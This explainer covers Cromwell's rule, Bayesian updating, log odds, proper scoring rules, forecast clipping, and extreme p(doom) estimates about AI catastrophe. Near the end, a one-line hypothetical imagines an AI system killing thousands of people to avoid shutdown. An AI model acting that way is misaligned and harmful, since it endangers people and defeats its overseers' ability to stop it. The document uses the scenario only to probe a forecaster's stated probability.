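# Cromwell's rule in AI forecasting: why not to assign probability 0 or 1

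## What Cromwell's rule says and why Bayesians hold it

Cromwell's rule is the principle in Bayesian statistics that no statement should be given probability 0 or 1 unless logic shows it to be false or true. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named it. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief and use Bayes' theorem to update it on new evidence. The main reason for the rule is that, under this theorem, no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), the rule applies whenever someone calls an outcome, such as a catastrophe from AI, impossible or certain.

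### The letter and the name

In the summer of 1650, Oliver Cromwell was outside Edinburgh with an English army. The Scottish church, the Kirk, supported the return of Charles II, and Cromwell wanted it to stop. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, he asked the ministers to consider that they might be wrong to think the Word of God was driving them. In his *Letter to the General Assembly of the Scottish Kirk* of 3 August, he wrote, "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken". (The bowels were then considered the seat of compassion.) He expressed less doubt about his own side. In the same letter, in the text headed *Oliver Cromwell on Possibly Being Wrong*, he assured the ministers of "light and comfort increasing upon us, day by day". Ten days later the Scottish commander, David Leslie, wrote to him that the Scots were resolved to fight, and the two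 armies fought at Dunbar in September.

Lindley turned Cromwell's plea into a rule about probabilities. According to the website *Understanding Uncertainty*, page 91 of his book of the same name advises against assigning probability 1 to an event unless logic can show that it is true, or probability 0 unless logic can show that it is false. In a well-known example from his textbook *Making Decisions*, he suggests leaving a small probability, such as one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. If you assigned probability 0, you would not change your mind even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

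Probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion both satisfy the rule. How close to 0 a forecaster should go is a separate question, which also depends on scoring penalties and the limits of forecasting platforms.

### Why a prior of 0 or 1 never moves

The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem reads:

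P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ ( P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H) )

If P(H) = 0, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is 0, so the posterior is 0 for any evidence E that had a nonzero probability. If P(H) = 1, then P(not-H) = 0, so the second term in the denominator, P(E | not-H)P(not-H), is also 0. The numerator and denominator are then equal, and the posterior is 1. In both cases, the strength of the evidence has no effect on the posterior.

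The theorem is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1−p). The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, gives an example in his essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on the site Read the Sequences. Someone rolls a die out of sight. A bell has a 20% chance of ringing if the die shows 1 and a 10% chance otherwise, and it rings. The prior odds of a 1 are 1:5 and the likelihood ratio is 20%/10% = 2, so the posterior odds are 2:5, a probability of about 29%.

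Lindley's example of a moon made of cheese works the same way with bigger numbers. Someone starts at odds of 1 to a million that the moon is cheese, and three laboratories test the samples. Each reports a result that is 1,000 times more likely if the moon is cheese than if it is rock. The reports are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the others more likely. The odds rise to 1 to 1,000 after the first report, to even after the second, and to 1,000 to 1 after the third, which is a probability of about 99.9%. Someone who started at 0 is still at 0, because multiplying 0 by 1,000 gives 0 each time. Both people might have said "no chance" before the flight, one loosely and one literally, but they now disagree almost completely, and more reports like these would widen the gap.

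Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* adds the converse. A person who starts with a probability between 0 and 1 will not reach either end after finitely many observations, so long as every likelihood ratio is finite. Exact certainty about the world therefore has to come from the prior, which is an odd place for it because the prior is set before the evidence is seen.

A forecaster can also assign probability 0 to the evidence itself. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability of both together divided by the probability of E. If E had probability 0, this is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. So if a forecaster gave no chance to any AI system passing some test, and then watches one pass it, they can't use Bayes' theorem to work out what to believe next.

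Ordinary updating can itself produce a probability of 0, because it treats the evidence as certain. Richard Jeffrey gives an example in *Subjective Probability* (2004). A bag holds an ordinary coin, a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and one falls onto the table and lies head up. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3, since that coin has two of the three heads in the bag. The probability that it is the two-tailed coin is exactly 0, but only if the observer is certain of having seen a head, and people do misread coins.

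Jeffrey, who held that no facts are known for certain, proposed a more general rule in which you work out the posterior for each thing you might have seen, then average the posteriors, weighting each by how sure you are that you saw that thing. Someone 99% sure of having seen a head gives the two-tailed coin a probability of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2/3, or about 0.7%. Hardly anyone would bother with this for a coin on a table, but the difference can matter a good deal for a benchmark result that might rest on leaked answers.

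### Log odds

The step from 99.999% to 100% feels short partly because of the scale on which probabilities are written. Yudkowsky, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, recommends using the logarithm of the odds. Multiplication then becomes addition, and each piece of evidence moves a belief by a fixed distance. The log odds in decibels are 10 × log₁₀(p/(1−p)), and base-2 logarithms give them in bits.

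| Probability | Odds | Decibels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 20 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 30 | 10.0 |
| 99.99% | 9,999:1 | 40 | 13.3 |
| 99.999% | 99,999:1 | 50 | 16.6 |
| 100% | no finite odds | infinite | infinite |

Probabilities below 50% have the matching negative values. In Yudkowsky's example, a claim with probability 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, raising the claim to −20, or about 1%. The cheese claim rose from −60 to +30 in three steps of 30.

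He also compares the gap from 0.502 to 0.503 with the gap from 0.9999 to 0.99999. In plain probability, the first gap is about eleven times larger. In decibels, the first runs only from 0.03 to 0.05, while the second runs from 40 to 50. Crossing the second gap takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, while crossing the first takes almost none. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can reach them.

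The fact that a scale puts 0 and 1 infinitely far away does not by itself show that they are illegitimate probabilities, since one could invent a scale that sends 50% to infinity. The log odds scale is useful because evidence adds up on it. The infinite distance to 0 and 1 on this scale restates the earlier result about Bayes' theorem in a form that is easier to see.

### Whether logic is exempt

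Lindley allowed probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic proves false or true. Yudkowsky, however, proposes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities at all, much as infinity is not an integer. He would like to be "a probability theorist who doesn't believe in absolute certainty". According to Arbital, the usual rule covers claims about the world, and some people would extend it to logical facts.

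One objection to Cromwell's rule is that probabilities must sum to 1, so some claims must have probability 1. For example, a die is certain to show a number from 1 to 6, and the six chances of 1/6 add up to 1. Jeffrey's book explains why probabilities must add up this way using a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The argument treats a probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. A ticket on "rain" and a ticket on "no rain" together pay exactly $1 whatever the weather, so anyone who sells the pair for 99 cents or buys it for $1.01 loses a cent. "Rain or no rain" therefore has probability 1, and "rain and no rain" has probability 0. Jeffrey keeps both values in the theory, reserving 1 for certainty that a claim is true and 0 for certainty that it is false.

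Yudkowsky answers that the die might land on its edge, or a meteor might hit it, so "some number from 1 to 6" was never quite certain. One could bring the total back to 1 by adding one symbol for all the possibilities nobody has considered, but he would rather have a theory that needs no such special symbols. He grants that mathematicians would then have to rederive the theorems that rely on probabilities summing to 1.

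The point about the die seems right to me, because a list of outcomes somebody has thought of is usually incomplete, and a careful forecaster leaves room for "something else". That reasoning doesn't apply to "rain or no rain", which covers every possibility. The essay expresses a wish for a replacement for the standard theory but doesn't offer one, and a forecaster who gave "it will happen or it won't" a probability slightly below 1 could lose money to Jeffrey's ticket-buyer. For claims about the world, which are nearly everything an AI forecaster handles, Lindley's version and Yudkowsky's give the same advice.

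### False, and shown to be false

The exemption for logic is difficult to apply because a mathematical statement can be false for years before anybody knows it. AI provided a large example in October 2026.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables satisfies every clause, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). If ETH is true, better algorithms may reduce the exponent, but they will still take exponential time.

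*Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a survey by the computer scientist Kazuhisa Seto, lists the best guaranteed running times for algorithms that use no randomness as 1.839ⁿ in 1979, 1.476ⁿ in 1996 and 1.328ⁿ in 2018. The base fell but the exponent remained n, which is consistent with ETH. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a note he had written two years earlier that calls ETH "widely believed". He based this partly on many people's failed attempts to do better and otherwise on his own opinion.

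On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm, whose running time is 2 to a power of order n × log log n ÷ √(log n). That power divided by n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation found by an internal Claude model. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler one.

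So ETH had been false all along. If Cromwell's rule exempted every logically false statement, the correct probability for ETH in 1999 would already have been 0, but nobody could have known that, so the rule would be useless as advice. A workable version keeps a statement's probability strictly between 0 and 1 until somebody has shown the statement to be true or false.

Standard probability theory does not easily accommodate uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements. It describes a reasoner with unlimited time to think, so it gives every logical truth probability 1 from the start, proved or not. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* calls for a theory of "computational knowledge", or what an observer with limited computing power can infer, even where its beliefs turn out wrong. Mathematicians already give odds on unproved statements, although this theory is unfinished.

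Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist, published his probability estimates in a 2019 chapter, and Seto reproduces the table. Williams gave ETH 70%. He gave 25% to SETH, a stronger hypothesis that was refuted along with ETH, and 80% to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. These figures are coherent because SETH implies ETH, ETH implies P ≠ NP, and a claim can never be more likely than something it implies. The table follows the workable reading of Lindley's rule, including its exemption, because only the entries TRUE and FALSE get 100% and 0%, while every open question gets between 5% and 99%.

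In a 2018 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow called Williams's 20% probability for P = NP "nearly 20% too high", which implies a probability close to 0 but still above it, as Cromwell's rule requires. He had been more guarded about SETH and similar assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), where he wrote that "we can't be completely confident that these assumptions are true" but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them soon.

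Suppose a machine-checked refutation is a million times more likely to appear if ETH is false than if it is true. Someone who starts at Williams's 70% goes from odds of 7:3 in favour to 7:3,000,000, a probability of about 2 in a million. Someone who starts at 99% ends at about 1 in 10,000. Someone who starts at 100% stays there, and has to conclude that the proof checker failed and that the people who posted simpler proofs also made mistakes. Only this last person broke Cromwell's rule, which allows confident belief in ETH. A probability of 99% may even have been reasonable in 2024.

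Practical experience could not have given much warning of this algorithm either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold. He also checked that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. Given the proof, Lindley's exemption allows probability 0 for ETH, while Yudkowsky's version of the rule would still require a tiny probability above 0.

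### Exact values on a continuous scale

Philosophers have a similar rule called *regularity*, which requires every possibility to have a probability above 0. David Lewis defended it for much the same reason Lindley gave, that someone who breaks it will refuse to believe some things whatever the evidence. The requirement causes problems when there are infinitely many possibilities.

Every item on an endless list can have a positive probability. If the first item gets 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the total is 1. This is impossible for every point on a continuous scale, such as the exact instant at which an event occurs. At most one instant can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have one above 1/3, and in general fewer than n can have one above 1/n, or the total would exceed 1. Going through n = 2, 3, 4 and so on therefore puts every instant with a positive probability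 on a single list. But an hour contains too many instants for any list, by an argument of Georg Cantor's that Jeffrey reproduces for sets of whole numbers. Almost all of them must therefore have probability exactly 0, even though the event can occur at any one of them.

Lewis avoided this problem by allowing infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary fraction. Timothy Williamson replied with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The tosses from the second onwards form the same kind of sequence, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. But the full sequence also requires the first toss to land heads, which halves the probability. So x = x/2, and the only solution is 0, even if infinitesimals are allowed. A defender of Lewis's view can deny that the two sequences must have equal probability, and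 the dispute is now about that assumption. Alan Hájek and Kenny Easwaran have also argued against regularity as a general requirement of rationality.

If these critics are right, "never 0 for anything possible" is false as a universal law, but this matters little to a forecaster. Nobody observes an exact instant. A clock reading covers an interval, however short, and an interval can have positive probability even when each point in it has probability 0. For continuous quantities like time, statisticians use a probability density, a curve for which the area under it over an interval is the probability of that interval. To update on evidence, they multiply the curve's height at each point by the likelihood of the evidence at that point, then rescale the curve so that the total area is 1.

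Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an AI capability arriving in any year after 2060 therefore makes Lindley's mistake for all of those years. Evidence of slow progress before 2060 cannot shift any probability past that date, and if 2060 ends without the capability, Bayes' rule again gives 0 divided by 0.

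## How close to 0 or 1 a forecast should go

Cromwell's rule allows a forecaster who thinks an event very unlikely to give it a probability such as 1%, 0.01% or one in a billion. A sensible first step in choosing between these figures is to consider the consequences of each being wrong.

### What an error costs

Forecasters measure that penalty with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One simple formula, the probability you gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions, illustrates this with a fair die. Someone who thinks a 6 has a 17% chance would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% and 0.80 by forecasting 5%. A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive by giving you the best expected score when you state your true belief.

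The two best-known proper rules are the log score and the Brier score. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here too 0 is perfect, but higher is worse. (Some authors add up the gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles the figure.)

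The Brier score and the log score differ most near 0 and 1. A yes-or-no forecast can't get a Brier score worse than 1, but there is no limit to how bad a log score can be. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a formula for the penalty for small errors. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a small error is about the same whatever the true probability. Under the log score, it is about 25 times as large at a true probability of 1% as at 50%.

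Metaculus, which bases its scores on the log score, warns its users about forecasts very close to certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to your log score if you are right and subtracts 2.3 if you are wrong, so it raises your expected score only if your real chance of being wrong is below about 0.4%.

A real AI forecast shows how the two rules score a bad miss. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity and about shorter-term events, including when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3%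 chance and the experts 8.6%. The scores for those two probabilities, each treated as a single forecast, are shown below with some others for comparison.

| Probability given to the gold medal | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.250 |
| 8.6% (experts) | −2.45 | 0.835 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | −3.77 | 0.955 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 1.000 |

A person who had called the medal impossible scored only 0.045 worse than the superforecasters on the Brier score, but infinitely worse on the log score. The infinite penalty fits Bayes' theorem, by which no evidence can raise a probability of 0. A forecaster who wants a score that enforces Cromwell's rule should therefore use the log score.

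Few people who run forecasting systems want infinite penalties. Metaculus accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%. On its "Baseline" scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0, these limits make the best possible score +99.9 and the worst −897. The average score was +13 as of November 2023, so one worst-case forecast cancels the points from about 69 average ones. For dates and quantities, Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every forecaster's curve. If a curve leaves out every year after 2060 and the question's range includes those years, this layer gives them a little probability.

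A system can limit either the forecast or the score, but limiting the score can encourage people to break Cromwell's rule. Metaculus limits the forecast, so someone who believes 0.01% has to enter 0.1%. A programmer might instead accept any forecast and put a floor under the score, so that nobody scores worse than if they had said 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that the log score with such a floor is no longer proper. For example, if an event with a true chance of 0.05% happens, a forecaster who said 0.05% and one who said 0 both get the floor score. If it doesn't happen, the one who said 0 does slightly better. With this floor, forecasting 0 gives a better expected score than forecasting the true chance whenever that chance is below about 0.27%.

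Researchers who train AI forecasters also have to decide how extreme a forecast can be. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight language model on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different proper scoring rule as the reward each time. They *clipped* the forecasts, raising any below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowering any above 99.9% to 99.9%. This kept the log score above about −6.9 and, as they note, reduced the penalty for overconfidence about unlikely events. On 965 new questions, the model trained on the log score still had the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the one trained on the Brier score and 0.110 for the original model. The result is weak evidence about extreme forecasts, because the main comparison used one training run per rule and the error is an average over the whole scale.

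The choice of limit matters more for systems that often claim certainty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that the confidence AI systems state in words often clusters near 0.95 or 1.00. Its experiments clip probabilities at one in a million, so a wrong answer given with certainty scores −13.8. Under Turtel and colleagues' limit, the same answer would score −6.9. Both scores depend on where a programmer set the limit, so neither measures how bad false certainty is.

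### What a track record can support

A proper score rewards you for stating what you believe, but you may be 99.9% confident when only 95% is justified. The natural check is your *calibration*, which is how closely your stated probabilities match how often your forecasts come true. If you are well calibrated, about 90% of the forecasts you make with 90% confidence come true.

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes an app that lets people practise judging how confident to be. Users answer questions on trivia, simple maths or politics, state their confidence, and immediately see a score. A curve shows how often they were right at each level of confidence. The app uses a rescaled log score, under which a true-or-false answer given with 50% confidence earns 0 points. An answer at 90% earns 8.6 points if right and loses 23.6 if wrong, while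 one at 99% earns 10 if right and loses 57 if wrong.

The app caps confidence at 99%. Greenberg set this limit because a single wrong answer could otherwise dominate a user's total, and because people have little intuition for differences between very small probabilities. Nobody could do enough rounds to become calibrated on events that happen once in 1,000 times. He also suspected that a few enormous losses would make people too timid.

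If a forecaster is wrong at a rate e, the chance of no errors in n independent forecasts is (1−e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n, so a perfect record on 100 forecasts is still compatible with an error rate of 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, as a claim of 99.9% requires, takes about 3,000 forecasts without an error, or about 4,700 with one. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million forecasts without an error. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median probability of one in a million for human extinction caused by AI by 2030, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, but no forecaster has a record anywhere near 3 million forecasts long.

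The 3/n figure is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the record, not the best guess. Someone who began by treating all error rates as equally likely would expect a rate of 1/(n+2) after n successes, about a third of that limit. A forecast of 99.9% can therefore still be right when the record is short, but most of the support for it has to come from something other than the record.

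The arithmetic also assumes independent errors, and errors about AI are often related. The olympiad was one of four AI benchmarks that the Forecasting Research Institute compared with the tournament's forecasts. The others were MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave the results on these three probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the four questions were unrelated, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. It is much more plausible that both groups underestimated how fast AI in general would improve, and that this one mistake affected all four forecasts. For the same reason, 3,000 correct forecasts that all depend on one trend continuing are much weaker evidence of good judgement than 3,000 independent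 ones.

People sometimes extend the demand for a record by challenging anyone who claims one-in-a-million confidence to make a million such statements and be wrong only about once. *Advancing Certainty*, an essay on the community site that hosts much of this debate, makes fun of the idea. Making one statement every ten seconds would take months without sleep, and an exhausted speaker would surely make mistakes. This is a fair complaint about the literal test, because such fatigue doesn't affect a single considered judgement.

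Some tiny probabilities can be justified without a forecaster's track record. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) repeats Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. A lottery organiser gets the probability by counting tickets, but someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has nothing to count, so an extreme probability has to come from an argument, which could be wrong.

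### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer begins with the observation that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

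The report supplies only P(X given A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. In the example, the argument looks very solid, so its chance of being flawed is put at 1 in 1,000. The catastrophe seems unlikely even if the argument is flawed, so that probability is also set at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total.

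Suppose an argument concludes that X can't happen. If the argument is sound, the probability of X is 0. But if the argument might be wrong, and X might happen if it is, a forecaster should give X a probability above 0. To work out how far above, the forecaster can multiply the probability that the argument is wrong by the probability that X happens if it is wrong.

Retraction rates offer a rough check on whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair estimate for a hidden flaw. Ord and colleagues looked at retractions in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, where the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. They used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The real rate of serious flaws should be higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted, but some retractions are for misconduct, and physics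 may have fewer errors than medicine. Even with these uncertainties, the evidence makes a failure rate of one in a billion very hard to believe.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State concluded that the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the reasoning. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The safety case treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The gap turned out to be harmless, because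 the corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

The possibility of a flaw in the analysis should raise a very small reported risk. If the reported risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so practically any value for P(X given not-A), the risk if the analysis is flawed, will be higher. At a reported risk of 40%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The same reasoning pulls down probabilities very close to 1.

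In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a statistical model that gives an incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. Programmers introduce serious bugs, and website staff swap candidates' names, far more often than once in a billion times. If something like that has happened, the forecast should return to what you would have believed without the model, which Alexander takes to be 50%. With a 1% chance of such a flaw, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 0.5%, or 5 million times the model's figure. Alexander notes in a footnote that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. Using 90% instead of 50%, the chance of losing is about 0.1%, or a million times the model's figure.

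His example also explains why lotteries are different. Bob has one ticket among a billion. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it favors Bob than anyone else, so his chance is one in a billion even if you are wrong about how the lottery works. The possibility that an argument is wrong raises a small probability only when the event would be more likely if the argument were wrong.

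Every argument might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the situation hopeless, because a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

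On the olympiad question, for example, a forecaster in 2022 might have had an argument that language models can't do original mathematics, which implied a 0.01% chance of a gold medal by 2025. If they were 90% sure of the argument, and would have given the medal a 20% chance without it, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, which is close to the superforecasters' estimate. The medal would still have surprised this forecaster, but a 2% forecast would have left them able to update.

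The weak point is P(X given not-A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate. In this example, the result depends almost entirely on the 20% assigned to it. Someone who uses 50% out of habit can get a substantial risk estimate from almost any claim, so anyone using the formula should justify that number as well as the chance of a flaw.

### The case against clipping

A cautious forecaster might decide never to go below 1% or above 99%. Under the log score, this limit seems to lose little compared with the error it guards against. Saying 1% when the right probability is 0.01% loses about 0.0095 in expected score, while saying 0.01% when the right probability is 1% loses about 0.036, nearly four times as much.

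Scoring rules don't measure how a forecast affects decisions. If the chance of a $1 billion loss is 0.01% but the forecast is clipped to 1%, someone deciding how much to spend on preventing it would work with an expected loss of $10 million instead of $100,000. This hundredfold overstatement of the risk would barely affect the forecaster's score.

Clipping can also make forecasts inconsistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster never goes below 0.1% and gives that probability each morning to a certain disaster happening before midnight. Over a year, those forecasts imply a 31% chance of the disaster, which may be much higher than the forecaster believes. A fixed limit doesn't account for the fact that probabilities should get smaller as the period gets shorter or the event more specific.

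Many people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when no limit requires it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to do this and to overestimate rare events, and that group averages can have the same bias. This is partly because a careless estimate of a 0.1% probability can be far too high but only very slightly too low. Such errors push the average towards the middle, and clipping forecasts adds to this bias.

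People usually treat a very small probability as if it were 0, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. A forecast of 1% for a rare disaster may therefore be too high, partly because someone asked for it.

The best argument for clipping is that outcomes are sometimes recorded wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyses questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a small share of the answers reversed. On these questions, a forecaster who knew every true probability would get a better log score by clipping. If 1% of answers are wrong, the best limits are about 2% and 98%, though they improve the score by only about 0.0002 per question.

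The risk of wrong resolution is a good reason to clip a forecast of what the record will show. If an event is practically impossible but 1% of such questions resolve wrongly, the chance of a recorded "yes" is about 1%. Somebody preparing for the event itself needs the smaller number, because an error in the record doesn't make the event happen. A forecaster who has worked out 0.01%, after allowing for the chance that their argument is wrong, should give that figure to the person making the decision and enter 0.1% on Metaculus. Readers should therefore take 0.1% there to mean "0.1% or less".

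## Judging an extreme p(doom) by the rule

A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%. Some well-known people have given figures much closer to 0 or 1. The table shows how far each figure is, in bits, from even odds.

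| Person | p(doom) | Date | Bits from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 0% | March 2024 | infinite |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | about 0% | December 2023 | about 8 × 10²⁶, read literally |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | below 0.01% | April 2024 | more than 13.3 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | undated | more than 4.2 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | September 2025 | 7.6 |
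| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.999999% | March 2024 | 26.6 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | June 2024 | 10.0 |

Andreessen's figure comes from Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*. Booch equated his with the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him. LeCun considers doom less likely than an asteroid strike, according to the *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Yudkowsky gave his 99.5% to the reporter who wrote The New York Times' *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom* (2025). Yampolskiy posted 99.999999% on X, then three months later told the podcaster Lex Fridman 99.9% for the next 100 years. The later figure implies a chance of survival 100,000 times as high, so it's doubtful that either was calculated.

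These people aren't all estimating the same thing. PauseAI warns that definitions of doom differ and that many people give no time span. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* counts both the enslavement and the end of humanity as doom. The definition can change the estimate a lot. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put about 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on extinction.

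Some figures are also conditional on somebody building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, guesses that Yudkowsky would give about 99% to catastrophe if somebody built a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Someone who agreed, but saw a 50% chance that governments would stop anyone from building one, could have a p(doom) of about 50%. Harms adds that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse any such number. According to the post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky would rather ask people which minimum policy would prevent extinction.

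### Three demands on a forecaster

Critics who call an extreme p(doom) overconfident may be applying different standards. Cromwell's rule forbids only assigning 0 or 1 to a claim that logic hasn't settled. A stricter standard is that forecasters should claim no more certainty than their evidence and the reliability of their arguments support. Some people go further and want everyone to stay in a middle range, because they think nobody understands AI well enough to justify a more extreme estimate.

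Only Andreessen's 0% breaks Cromwell's rule, and it may be rounding, since anything below 0.5% rounds to 0%. He was also trying to win a public argument. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen wrote his essay on AI because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. One could find out whether he means exactly 0 by asking whether his estimate would rise if an AI system killed thousands of people to avoid being shut down. If it would, his estimate is already above 0.

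Booch's estimate is above 0, as the rule requires, but his comparison implies an extremely small probability. A room of 50 cubic metres holds about 2.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If a "corner" is an eighth of the room, each molecule has a 1 in 8 chance of being there, which is 3 bits, so raising his probability to 50% would take about 8 × 10²⁶ bits of evidence. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that a hoax or hallucination would show him convincing signs of an AI takeover when none was happening. Seeing those signs could then supply at most 40 bits. Taken literally, his estimate would be as immovable as 0, because no evidence he could obtain would overcome it. He was presumably exaggerating, but the comparison is poor anyway, because nobody can count the ways AI might develop as physicists can count molecules.

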